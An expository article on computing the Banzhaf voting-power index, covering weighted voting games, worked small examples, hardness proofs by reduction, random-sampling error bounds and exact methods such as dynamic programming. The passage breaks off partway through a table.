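# Computing Banzhaf voting power: exact calculation, random sampling, and accuracy in large electorates

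## What the Banzhaf index measures and how computing cost is counted

The Banzhaf index measures how much one voter's choice matters under a given voting rule. It is the probability that the voter's choice decides the outcome when every other voter tosses a fair coin to choose yes or no. The index is 1 for a dictator and 0 for someone whose vote never makes any difference. It applies to any body that votes on yes-or-no questions, such as a county board, a shareholders' meeting, the Council of the European Union or the United States Electoral College.

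People calculate the index because a member's share of the votes often differs from its share of the influence. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and pass motions by simple majority. Any two members can pass a motion and no member can do so alone, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%. Courts in New York State have accepted the Banzhaf index as a measure of weighted voting systems, and many American counties have hired mathematicians or computer scientists to calculate it, according to Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*.

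The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, but mainstream scholars then forgot it (Felsenthal and Machover 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*). The American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 while attacking weighted voting in legislatures. The sociologist James Coleman published close variants in 1971, apparently unaware of either man's work.

### Weights, coalitions and swings

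A weighted voting game is a voting body fully defined by a quota and a list of weights. The weight w_i is the number of votes that voter i casts, and the quota q is the number of yes votes a motion needs to pass. A game with n voters is usually written [q; w_1, w_2, ..., w_n]. The term "game" comes from game theory, as does "player", which many papers use instead of "voter".

A coalition is any set of voters who vote yes, whether or not they have made a deal. In a weighted voting game, a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to q or more, and otherwise it loses.

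A swing for voter i is a coalition of the other voters that loses without voter i and wins with voter i. In a weighted game this means that the others' yes votes total at least q − w_i and at most q − 1, if all the numbers are whole. The Banzhaf index is then

β_i = (number of swings for voter i) / 2^(n−1).

The divisor is the number of coalitions that the other n − 1 voters can form, with each voter either in or out. Under the coin-flip assumption, each of them decides by an independent toss of a fair coin. All of those coalitions are then equally likely, so the fraction that are swings is the probability that voter i decides the vote. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defended this assumption as a way to isolate the power that the rules themselves confer. He argued that a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little chance of tipping the state's result because of how other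 citizens choose to vote, which the index deliberately leaves out.

The definition requires only that every coalition either wins or loses, so voters need not have weights. Some rules that mention no weights can still be written as weighted games. Napel shows that, if abstentions are ignored, the United Nations Security Council is the game with quota 39 in which the five permanent members each have weight 7 and the ten others each have weight 1. The qualified majority rule of the Council of the European Union has no such representation. For a rule of that kind, or one embedded in a computer program, the only available operation may be a coalition query, which checks whether a given coalition wins. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) bases its whole method on this operation.

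### The game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1

The four voters are A, B, C and D, in descending order of weight. For each voter, the other three can form 2^3 = 8 coalitions. A casts four votes, so A decides the outcome when the others cast between two and five yes votes. This gives A five swings: B alone (three votes), C alone (two), B and C (five), B and D (four), and C and D (three). In the remaining three cases A cannot change the outcome: the motion fails if none of the others or only D votes yes, and it passes if all three do.

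| Voter (weight) | Yes votes needed from the others | Swings | Number | β | Normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 2 to 5 | B; C; BC; BD; CD | 5 | 5/8 | 5/12 |
| B (3) | 3 to 5 | A; AD; CD | 3 | 3/8 | 3/12 |
| C (2) | 4 or 5 | A; AD; BD | 3 | 3/8 | 3/12 |
| D (1) | exactly 5 | BC | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The last column holds the normalised index, which is voter i's swings divided by the total swings of all voters, here 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12. The shares therefore add up to 1.

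B and C have equal power although B has 50% more votes. Replacing C with B in any coalition doesn't change the result, because either of them wins with A and neither wins with D alone. A voter can even have votes but no power. As Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972, but its index was 0. The quota was 12, and the other five states had weights 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Luxembourg could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 yes votes, which is impossible because their weights are all even.

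The four values of β in the small game add up to 3/2 because two voters can be decisive at once. When A and B vote yes and the others vote no, either A or B could defeat the motion by switching to no. For the same reason, one cannot add the indices of several voters to get the power of an alliance. In the 1958 Council, France and Germany each had an index of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, a total of 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three voting as a bloc would have had 0.75.

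### Which number to divide by

Everyone who computes the index counts the same swings, but they divide the count by different numbers, so readers need to know the divisor to interpret a published figure. The possibilities for voter A in the small game are as follows.

| Divisor | Voter A's figure | Sum over all four voters | How to recover β |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the raw count) | 5 | 12 | divide by 2^(n−1) |
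| 2^(n−1) | 5/8 | 3/2 | already β |
| 2^n | 5/16 | 3/4 | multiply by 2 |
| all voters' swings | 5/12 | 1 | multiply by (all voters' swings) / 2^(n−1) |

Dividing by 2^n goes back to Penrose's 1946 paper. He defined power as the amount by which a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Voter A is on the winning side in 13 of the 16 ways in which four people can vote, and 13/16 − 1/2 = 5/16. In a 1952 booklet Penrose doubled his measure, which made it equal to β. Careless counting can also produce an error of a factor of two. In the 1958 Council, Belgium had 6 swings among the 32 coalitions of the other states. With Belgium's own vote included, the Council could vote in 64 ways, and Belgium could have reversed the outcome in 12 of them. Its power is therefore 6/32, or equivalently 12/64, and dividing 6 by 64 gives half the true value.

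Recovering β from the normalised index requires the total number of swings, which many published tables omit. This matters when comparing two rules, as an example in Felsenthal and Machover's 2004 history shows. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has β = 1/4 and a normalised share of 1/3. If the fourth voter is given a vote, so that the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's β rises to 3/8 while the share falls to 1/4. Looking only at the shares, one would conclude that the first voter had lost power, although that voter now decides the outcome more often. Shares are suitable for comparing voters under one rule, but comparing rules requires β.

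Coleman's two variants divide a voter's swings by the number of winning coalitions ("power to prevent action") or by the number of losing coalitions ("power to initiate action"). The small game has 7 winning and 9 losing coalitions, so A scores 5/7 and 5/9. The harmonic mean of these two scores is 5/8, which equals A's β.

Papers use the same symbol for different versions of the index. Matsui and Matsui write β for the absolute index, with divisor 2^(n−1), while Felsenthal and Machover in 2003 write β for the normalised index and ψ for the absolute one. A quick way to identify the version is to run the program, or work the paper's formula, on three voters with one vote each and a quota of 2. The answer is 1/2 if the divisor is 2^(n−1), 1/4 if it is 2^n, and 1/3 if the index is normalised. The test cannot distinguish the normalised index from the Shapley–Shubik index, which also gives 1/3.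 That index, the other common measure of voting power, is the share of all n! orderings of the voters in which voter i's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

### Steps, and how fast they multiply

Computer scientists measure how the work grows with the size of a problem by counting the elementary steps a method needs, such as additions and comparisons, as a function of the length of the input. For a weighted voting game, the input is the quota and the weights, and its length is roughly the number of digits needed to write them down. The count is usually a worst case, which is an upper limit that holds for every input of a given length.

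A method takes exponential time if its number of steps is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the input grows by a fixed amount. Listing all coalitions takes exponential time because each additional voter doubles the list. The Electoral College has 51 voters if each state and the District of Columbia counts as one. For any one voter, there are 2^50 coalitions of the others, about 1.1 million billion, and checking them at a billion per second would take 13 days. With ten more voters, it would take 36 years. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more voters in the same time.

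A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the number of steps grows as the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the steps by eight, however long the input is. Computer scientists use polynomial time as their working definition of "fast", although a method with a large exponent can be slow in practice.

Some methods that are important for voting power fall between these two cases, because their number of steps depends on both the number of voters and the size of the quota. Matsui and Matsui, for example, give a procedure that finds every powerless voter in a number of steps proportional to n × q. For the Electoral College, with a quota of 270, that product is only 51 × 270 = 13,770. The method is still not polynomial, because a number's size grows much faster than its length. A weight of a billion takes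 ten digits to write. An eleventh digit lengthens the input by one character but makes the number ten times as large, so the number of steps can also grow tenfold.

Adding nine zeros to the quota and to every weight in the Electoral College lengthens the text by 468 characters and leaves the winning coalitions unchanged, but it multiplies n × q by a billion. Dividing by the common factor reverses this increase, but shareholdings such as 1,000,000,007 and 998,244,353 may have no common factor. A method of this type takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the number of voters and the size of the quota, rather than the quota's number of digits. It is fast when the weights are small whole numbers and impractical when they have thirty digits.

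### Does a solution exist, and how many are there?

Voter D in the small game has a swing if some of the numbers 4, 3 and 2 add up to exactly 5. Such a set is easy to find among three numbers but may be very hard to find among three hundred long ones. Even then, a proposed set can be checked by adding it up. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Whether voter i has any swing is a question in NP, and the evidence is the swing.

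Computing the Banzhaf index requires the number of swings, not only whether one exists. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is quick to check. Voter D has exactly one swing, so the answer to the existence question is "yes" and the answer to the counting question is "one". Counting is at least as hard as deciding existence, because a solution exists whenever the count is not zero. It can be much harder, because finding one solution gives little idea how many others there are.

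A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Matsui and Matsui report that deciding whether the smallest voter has any power is NP-complete and that computing that voter's Banzhaf index is #P-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either problem.

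Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method for computing the index is impossible. Whether every problem in NP has such a method is the P versus NP problem. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but Maier (2026) noted in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that the question was still open in late November 2026. A claim that computing the index of a weighted game "takes exponential time" therefore rests on the best known methods and a widely held conjecture. It also concerns the worst case, so the index for a particular county board may be easy to compute.

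### How wrong an estimate may be

When exact counting takes too much computation, one can estimate β_i by drawing k coalitions at random, tossing a fair coin for each voter. For each coalition, one checks whether voter i would be decisive given how the others voted. The estimate is the fraction of the k samples in which voter i is decisive.

The absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, and the relative error is that distance as a fraction of the true value. If the true index is 0.125 and the estimate is 0.135, the absolute error is 0.01 and the relative error is 8%. Random samples can always be unrepresentative, so no finite number of them guarantees a given accuracy. A statement about accuracy must therefore include a failure probability δ, the permitted chance that the estimate misses by more than the stated error. Bachrach and colleagues combine δ with an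 absolute error ε in an interval, the estimate plus or minus ε, that contains the true index with probability at least 1 − δ.

An experiment with four samples for voter D, whose true index is 1/8, shows how the three interact. The chance that D is decisive in none of the samples is (7/8)^4, about 59%, and the estimate is then 0. The chance that D is decisive in exactly one is about 33%, and the estimate is then 1/4. Both estimates are off by exactly 1/8. In the remaining 8% of cases, D is decisive at least twice and the error is larger. Four samples therefore give an absolute error of at most ε = 1/8 with a failure probability of about δ = 0.08, but the relative error is always at least 100%.

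For voter A, with an index of 5/8, the same absolute error of 1/8 would be a relative error of only 20%. An absolute error guarantee is less useful when the index is smaller. If the true index is 0.0001, an estimate of zero satisfies a guarantee that the absolute error is at most 0.01, and the index can be even smaller in an electorate of millions.

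## Why exact calculation can take exponential time

The most direct way to compute the Banzhaf index, called brute force, is to list every coalition of the other voters, add up its votes, and count the swings. At a billion coalitions per second, this takes 13 days for one voter in the Electoral College and about 2 × 10^13 years for one voter among 100, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Brute force is even slower for the Shapley–Shubik index if a program goes through the orderings of the voters. Thirteen voters have 6.2 billion orderings, and Bachrach and colleagues noted that a standard PC of the time needed about an hour for a game of that size.

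These times are for one method, and a problem with one slow method may also have a fast one. Matsui and Matsui report in their survey that a program by Ogawa computed the indices of the whole Electoral College, with the weights of the 1990s, in a few minutes on an ordinary workstation. The largest state, with 54 votes, had an index of 0.466, and each of the eight members with 3 votes had 0.023. Without listing the coalitions, the program counted how many reach each possible vote total. Even a list of only the minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves, would have had more than 51 trillion entries.

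When all voters are alike, the index can be calculated without a program. With 101 voters, one vote each and a quota of 51, a voter is decisive when exactly 50 of the other 100 vote yes. The probability of this is the number of ways to choose 50 voters from 100, divided by 2^100, or about 0.08. Because shortcuts like this exist, a proof that the index is hard to compute has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

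### Splitting a list of numbers in half

Computer scientists prove that a problem is hard by reduction. They show how to rewrite every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new problem, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one.

The reduction for voting power starts from the partition problem, which is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total. The reduction turns the list into a weighted voting game in four steps.

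1. Add up the numbers and call the total M. If M is odd, no even split exists, and the answer is no.
2. Create one voter for each number, with that number as the voter's weight.
3. Add one more voter, X, with weight 1.
4. Set the quota at M/2 + 1, which is just above half of all the votes.

Voter X has one vote, so X is decisive only when the other votes in favor total exactly M/2, one less than the quota. Each swing for X therefore splits the list of numbers into two sets with equal sums. X has some power if and only if such a split exists.

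Take the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The total is 10, so the quota is 6, and the game with X included is [6; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. X's swings are the sets of the six numbers that add up to 5:

| Type of set | Number of sets | Numbers left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 2 + 2 + 1 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 | 3 + 2 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 + 1 + 1 |

The list has five even splits, and each gives two swings because either half can be the coalition that votes yes. That makes 10 swings among the 2^6 = 64 coalitions of the other voters, so X's index is 10/64, or about 0.16.

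The list 3, 3, 3, 1 also adds up to 10, but no subset adds up to 5. In the game [6; 3, 3, 3, 1, 1], any two of the large voters can pass a motion, but one large voter with both small ones has only five votes, so X never changes the outcome and its index is 0.

Rewriting the list takes one addition per number and one halving, so a polynomial-time method for the Banzhaf index would also decide the partition problem in polynomial time. Computing the index is therefore at least as hard as partition, but a fast method for partition would not necessarily compute the index.

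Computing the index is likely to be harder because it requires a count. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, trace the hardness of counting to a puzzle about triples. Given a set of people and a list of possible three-person teams, the task is to count the ways to choose teams so that everybody is in exactly one. Earlier researchers had shown that this counting problem is #P-complete.

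If the people are A to F and the possible teams are ABC, DEF, ABD and CEF, each team can be written as a number with one column per person, using 1 for members and 0 for everyone else: 111000, 000111, 110100 and 001011. A choice of teams covers everybody exactly once if its numbers add up to 111111. Longer lists of teams need wider columns, so that no column can carry into the next. Suppose these numbers are the weights of four voters, a fifth voter X has weight 1, and the quota is 111112. X then has a swing only when the other voters in a coalition have a total weight of 111111. This happens twice, with ABC and DEF and with ABD and CEF, so X's index is 2/16.

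Every step preserves the number of solutions, so anyone who can count swings can count team choices, and through them the solutions of every problem in #P. The example also shows that the difficulty enters the voting game through the weights, which grow by at least one digit with each person added to the puzzle.

### No power, equal power and more power

A 1979 textbook by Garey and Johnson listed the problem of deciding whether a voter has any power as NP-complete but gave no proof. Prasad and Kelly (1990) proved in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* that deciding whether a power index is non-zero is NP-complete and that computing the absolute Banzhaf index is #P-complete.

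Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, used the extra voter X of weight 1 to prove that the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete too. That index counts orderings of the voters, so a swing's contribution depends on the size of the coalition. They therefore started from lists of m numbers in which every solution contains the same number k of them. X's Shapley–Shubik index is then k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)! times the number of solutions. The Banzhaf index doesn't need this restriction because it counts every coalition equally.

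Exact calculation is no easier for large voters than for small ones. Matsui and Matsui (1998), in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, add two large voters to the list, P with weight M + 1 and R with weight M, and set the quota at 3M/2 + 1. The list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 has total M = 10, so the game is [16; 11, 10, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Replacing P with R changes the result only when exactly one of them votes yes and the small voters cast five yes votes. The yes votes then total 16 with P but only 15 with R. P therefore has 74 swings out of 128 and R has 54. If the list could not be split evenly, each would have 64 swings and an index of 1/2.

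Deciding whether the largest voter has more power than the second largest is therefore also NP-complete. It stays hard even when both indices are easy to estimate. For a list of 40 long numbers with a single even split, the indices of P and R are both about one half, but it is hard to tell whether they are equal because they differ by only 2/2^40, about two parts in a trillion.

For X, by contrast, even a rough answer can be hard to get. A method that guaranteed a relative error below 50% would have to return 0 when X has no power and a positive number when X has some, so it would solve the partition problem. Similarly, *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Shapley–Shubik index within a constant factor unless P = NP.

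Members of a voting body often want to know whether a proposed rule would give them more power than the present one. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that this question is PP-complete (PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time"). The answer to a question in NP is yes if at least one candidate piece of evidence passes a quick check, while for a question in PP more than half of the candidates must pass. PP contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

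Comparing a voter's power under two rules has this majority form. We can assume that both rules have n voters, because we can add voters of weight 0 to the smaller one. The candidates are the coalitions of the other n − 1 voters, each in two copies, one labelled "new" and one labelled "old". A "new" copy passes if it is a swing under the new rule, and an "old" copy passes if it is not a swing under the old rule. If the voter has s swings under the new rule and t under the old one, then s + 2^(n−1) − t copies pass. This is more than half of the 2^n copies exactly when s is greater than t.

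When the rule changes from [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] to [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], for example, the first voter goes from two swings to three. Then 3 + 8 − 2 = 9 of the 16 copies pass, which is a majority, so the voter has gained power. In large games, each copy is still quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find out whether more than half of them pass.

Questions about removing voters are harder still. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) studies whether removing at most k voters can lower a given voter's Banzhaf index, with Britain's departure from the European Union as a motivating case. In the game [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], a voter of weight 2 has an index of 1/4. If a voter of weight 3 leaves and the quota stays at 8, the index falls to 3/16. If another voter of weight 2 leaves instead, it stays at 1/4.

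The class NP^PP in the title of Kaczmarek and Rothe's paper combines a search among the possible sets of departing voters with a PP-type comparison to check each set. They point out that this matters in practice because general-purpose solvers cope with many NP-hard problems but, as far as they know, have not succeeded on classes anywhere near as large as NP^PP.

### Rules known only through coalition queries

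All these results assume that the weights and the quota are known. Bachrach and colleagues study the case where a method can learn about the rule only through coalition queries. They consider a voter Z and n other voters, where n is even. Any deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, needs on the order of 2^n/√n queries to guarantee an absolute error smaller than c/√n in Z's Banzhaf power, where c is a fixed constant. This accuracy is modest, since 1/√n is still 0.1 when n is 100.

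The proof compares two kinds of voting rule. Under both, a coalition wins if it contains more than half of the n voters other than Z and loses if it contains fewer than half, whether or not Z belongs to it. Z can therefore matter only when exactly n/2 of the others vote yes. A coalition of exactly n/2 voters always loses without Z.

- Under the null rule, the middle coalitions lose with Z as well, so Z's index is 0.
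- Under a half-and-half rule, exactly half of the middle coalitions win when Z joins. Z's index is then half the number of middle coalitions divided by 2^n, which is about 0.4/√n.

Suppose an opponent answers the queries without having chosen the rule beforehand. Whenever the method tries a middle coalition together with Z, the opponent replies that it loses. As long as the method has tried no more than half of the middle coalitions, at least half are untried, so the replies are consistent with both the null rule and a half-and-half rule whose winning middle coalitions are all among the untried ones.

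A deterministic method makes the same queries and receives the same replies in both cases, so it returns the same estimate. The true index is 0 in one case and about 0.4/√n in the other, so the estimate must be wrong by at least about 0.2/√n in one of them. To guarantee a smaller error, the method has to query more than half of the middle coalitions.

With four voters A, B, C and D besides Z, the middle coalitions are the six pairs. Suppose queries show that AC, BD and BC all lose with Z. AB, CD and AD may still win with Z, so Z's index could be 0 or 3/16. With 50 other voters, it takes more than 63 trillion queries to tell an index of 0 from one of 0.056. With 100 others, it takes 5 × 10^28.

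This limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. It counts only queries, so it would hold even if the method had unlimited computing power between them. However, it does depend on the opponent being able to predict the queries. Under any half-and-half rule, a method that picks middle coalitions at random has an even chance of finding a winning one at each attempt, and the chance that 20 attempts all miss is about one in a million. Bachrach and colleagues prove a separate limit for randomised methods, but it applies only to much finer accuracy.

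They also state that the limit does not apply to games with a short description, such as a list of weights. The rules in the proof generally cannot be expressed as weights. In the example with six pairs, AB and CD win with Z, while AC and BD lose with Z. If the voters had weights and the quota were q, the two winning coalitions would total at least 2q votes and the two losing ones fewer than 2q. But each pair of coalitions contains A, B, C and D once and Z twice, so the totals would be equal.

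*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) cites a theorem by Taylor and Zwicker that gives a general test for whether a voting rule has weights. It does if and only if no exchange of members among winning coalitions can turn all of them into losing ones.

### Many voters, long weights, varied weights

The #P-completeness of weighted voting games rules out a polynomial-time method only if some problems in #P have none, whereas the query limit holds without this assumption. The assumption is safer than P ≠ NP. *The complexity of power indices in voting games with incompatible players* (Jané Ballarín, 2023) notes that if P ≠ NP, some counting problems have no polynomial-time method, but that counting might remain hard even if P = NP. #P-completeness also does not show that 2^n steps are necessary, because a method can be far faster than brute force and still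 not be polynomial.

Exact calculation is hard only when a weighted game has both many voters and long weights. Twenty voters with thirty-digit weights are easy, because there are only 2^19 = 524,288 coalitions of the others to check for each voter. A thousand voters with weights of at most 100 are also easy. According to *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, a pseudo-polynomial algorithm by Bilbao and colleagues finds one voter's index in a number of steps proportional to n × q, the number of voters times the quota. The weights here total at most 100,000, so with a simple majority n × q is at most about 50 million. Complexity theorists call the problem weakly #P-complete, as opposed to strongly #P-complete problems, which remain hard even if every number in them is small.

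For exact calculation to take exponential time, the voters must also have many different weights. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a method that runs in polynomial time if the number of different weights stays within a fixed limit as the number of voters grows. Voters with equal weights are interchangeable, so only the number of yes votes at each weight matters. In the weighted version of the United Nations Security Council, five members have weight 7 and ten have weight 1. The fifteen members can form 32,768 coalitions, but there are only 6 × 11 = 66 combinations of yes-vote counts. Replacing 7 and 1 with thirty-digit weights would not increase that number.

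Voters with unequal weights can still have equal power. Matsui and Matsui give a quick test for this. All voters have the same power if, for some number k, the k voters with the smallest weights together reach the quota and the k − 1 voters with the largest weights do not. A coalition then wins exactly when it has at least k voters. The council with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes passes the test with k = 2, because 37 + 15 is a majority and 48 is not.

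Several other questions are easy to answer for every weighted game. Aziz shows that a single pass through the list of weights finds any voter with a veto, meaning that the votes of all the others fall short of the quota. The same pass finds any dictator, a voter who can pass a motion alone and without whom no motion passes. Checking whether a shareholder can block a decision therefore doesn't require computing an index.

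### Hard games with small weights or none

Small numbers may not help when a voting rule is not a single list of weights. How hard the index is to compute depends on how the rule is represented, and Aziz compares four representations.

| Description of the rule | Does a voter have any power? | Number of a voter's swings |
|---|---|---|
| All winning coalitions | polynomial time | polynomial time |
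| All minimal winning coalitions | one pass through the list | #P-complete |
| One quota with weights | NP-hard | #P-complete |
| Several quotas with weights, all of which a coalition must meet | NP-hard | #P-complete |

The first row is less favorable than it looks, because a complete list of winning coalitions usually has about as many entries as the brute-force calculation has steps. For the Electoral College, the list would have about 10^15 entries.

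The list of minimal winning coalitions is often far shorter than the list of all winning coalitions, and a voter has power exactly when they appear on it. Counting the swings is still hard, for a reason unrelated to weights. Aziz considers rules in which every minimal winning coalition is a pair of voters. Such a rule can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each voter and a line joining each winning pair. A coalition loses if it contains no joined pair, so the voters outside it include at least one end of every line. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover. Counting the losing coalitions therefore means counting vertex covers, which is #P-complete.

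To turn this into a question about power, Aziz adds a new voter V to every minimal winning coalition. V then has a veto, and its swings are the winning coalitions of the original rule. Suppose the original minimal winning coalitions are AB and BC, so the winning coalitions are AB, BC and ABC. Adding V makes the minimal winning coalitions ABV and BCV, and V has a swing in three of the eight possible coalitions of A, B and C. The original number of winning coalitions is 8 minus the number of vertex covers, which is five here, so V's exact index gives the number of vertex covers.

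In games on networks, the voters are often the lines. *Spanning connectivity games* (Aziz, Lachish and colleagues, 2009) studies a game in which a coalition of lines wins if it connects all the points. In a triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner by a single line, a coalition wins if it contains that line and at least two sides of the triangle. The attached line has four swings out of a possible eight, so its index is 1/2. Each side of the triangle has two swings, so its index is 1/4.

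The attached line has one swing for each way to keep the rest of the network connected, and these ways are hard to count in a large network. Aziz and colleagues prove that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete in these games, even though the lines have no weights. They also give a polynomial-time method for graphs of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in structure.

*Computing the Banzhaf Power Index in Network Flow Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2007) reaches a similar result for networks that carry goods or data. Each participant controls one line, and a coalition wins if its lines can carry a flow of a given size from a source to a target. The index could guide the division of a maintenance budget among the lines, but computing it is #P-complete in general. The paper also gives polynomial-time methods for some restricted kinds of network.

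Restrictions on who may cooperate can make the calculation hard even when all voters have equal weight. Jané Ballarín considers voting bodies in which some pairs of voters are incompatible. A coalition wins only if it contains a group that reaches the quota and has no incompatible pair. Suppose every voter has weight 1, the quota is 2, and a voter U is compatible with everybody. U is then decisive exactly when at least one other voter votes yes and all the others voting yes are incompatible with one another. If the other voters are A, B and C, and only A and B are incompatible, U's swings are A, B, C and AB. These are 4 of the 8 possible coalitions of the other voters, so U's index is 4/8.

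In a large body, U's swings are the groups of mutually incompatible voters. Counting such groups is #P-complete even for some restricted patterns of incompatibility, so the problem is strongly #P-complete. Jané Ballarín reports the same result for weighted games in which a group can cooperate only if a communication network connects its members.

Small weights help again if the incompatibilities leave only a few maximal compatible groups, which are groups that cannot add another voter without creating an incompatible pair. An existing algorithm then takes a number of steps proportional to n × W^m, where W is the total weight and m is the number of such groups. For 50 voters with a total weight of 100, this product is 50 million with three groups and 5 × 10^21 with ten.

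## Choosing and running an exact method

Exact calculation is hard when a voting body has many voters with large and varied weights, but few real bodies do. A county board has few voters, the members of the United Nations Security Council have only two different weights, and the Electoral College has small whole-number weights. Each case suits a different method. The simplest method that finishes in time is a sensible first choice, because a simple program is less likely to contain errors.

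### Listing every coalition

Full enumeration, or brute force, works for any rule and counts every voter's swings in a single pass through all 2^n coalitions. If a coalition's total T reaches the quota q, each member with more than T − q votes is decisive, and the program adds one to that member's count. In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the coalition ABC has nine votes, three more than it needs, so A, with four votes, is decisive, while B and C are not.

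The program can order the coalitions so that each differs from the previous one by a single voter. It can then compute each coalition's total weight with one addition or subtraction, and it needs memory for one counter per voter. With 30 voters there are about a billion coalitions, so the additions take about a second at a billion per second, although checking the members of each winning coalition can multiply the time by up to 30. With 40 voters, the additions alone take 18 minutes at the same speed.

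Enumeration only needs to check whether each coalition wins, so it works even for voting rules without weights. It is also worth writing to test a faster program. If the two agree on a few hundred random games with ten voters, the faster one is probably correct.

### Grouping voters with equal weights

When many voters have the same weight, a program can go through the possible numbers of yes voters at each weight instead of every possible set of yes voters. In the weighted version of the Security Council, [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, ..., 1], a permanent member is decisive when the others cast between 32 and 38 yes votes. This requires all four other permanent members, who have 28 votes together, and at least four of the ten non-permanent members. There are 848 ways to choose those non-permanent members, so a permanent member's index is 848/2^14, or about 0.052. A non-permanent member is decisive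 only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent members vote yes. This can happen in 84 ways, so the index is 84/2^14, or about 0.005.

According to Aziz and Paterson, the Banzhaf indices of all n voters can be computed in about k × (n/k)^k steps when there are k different weights. For 100 voters, that is about 1.6 million steps with four different weights and 100 billion with ten. The weights can be any size and need not be whole numbers.

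The simplest cases need only a formula. Suppose one shareholder has 30 votes, 70 others have one vote each, and the quota is 51. The large shareholder is decisive when between 21 and 50 of the small ones vote yes, which has a probability of 0.9997. A small shareholder is decisive when the large one votes yes with exactly 20 of the other 69 small ones, or votes no while exactly 50 of them vote yes. The combined probability is about 0.00014. The large shareholder has 30 times as many votes as a small one but about 7,000 times as much power.

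Exact calculation is also easy when the weights fall steeply. If every weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, no two coalitions have the same total. For this case, Aziz and Paterson report a method by Chakravarty, Goel and Sastry that finds all the indices in a number of steps proportional to n. Their example is [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1]. The first voter has an index of 12/16, the second and third have 4/16 each, and the last two have no power, because 18 + 2 + 1 falls one vote short. Aziz and Paterson also prove that the problem is NP-hard again if each weight has to exceed only the sum of the weights after the next one.

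### Counting coalitions by vote total

If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can treat coalitions with the same number of votes as interchangeable. It keeps a table in which c(x) is the number of coalitions with exactly x votes, for x from 0 to q − 1. The table starts with only the empty coalition, so c(0) is 1 and every other entry is 0. The program then adds the voters one at a time. A voter of weight w changes each entry from c(x) to c(x) + c(x − w), because a coalition with x votes either excludes the voter or consists of the voter and a coalition with x − w votes.

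Computer scientists call this approach dynamic programming. For the small game, it goes as follows.

| Voters included | c(0) | c(1) | c(2) | c(3) | c(4) | c(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A program that overwrites a single row must work from the largest x down to the smallest, because the other direction would count the same voter more than once.

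Multiplying polynomials does the same arithmetic. Each voter of weight w contributes a factor 1 + x^w, where the 1 stands for a no vote and x^w for a yes vote. For the small game, the product is

(1 + x^4)(1 + x^3)(1 + x^2)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^2 + 2x^3 + 2x^4 + 2x^5 + 2x^6 + 2x^7 + x^8 + x^9 + x^10.

This is the game's generating function. Each exponent is a vote total, and its coefficient is the number of coalitions with that total. The term 2x^5, for example, stands for the two coalitions with 5 votes, AD and BC. Voter i's number of swings is the sum of the coefficients from x^(q − w_i) to x^(q − 1) in the product of the other voters' factors.

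| Voter | Product without the voter's factor | Coefficients to add | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 1 + x + x^2 + 2x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6 | x^2 to x^5: 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
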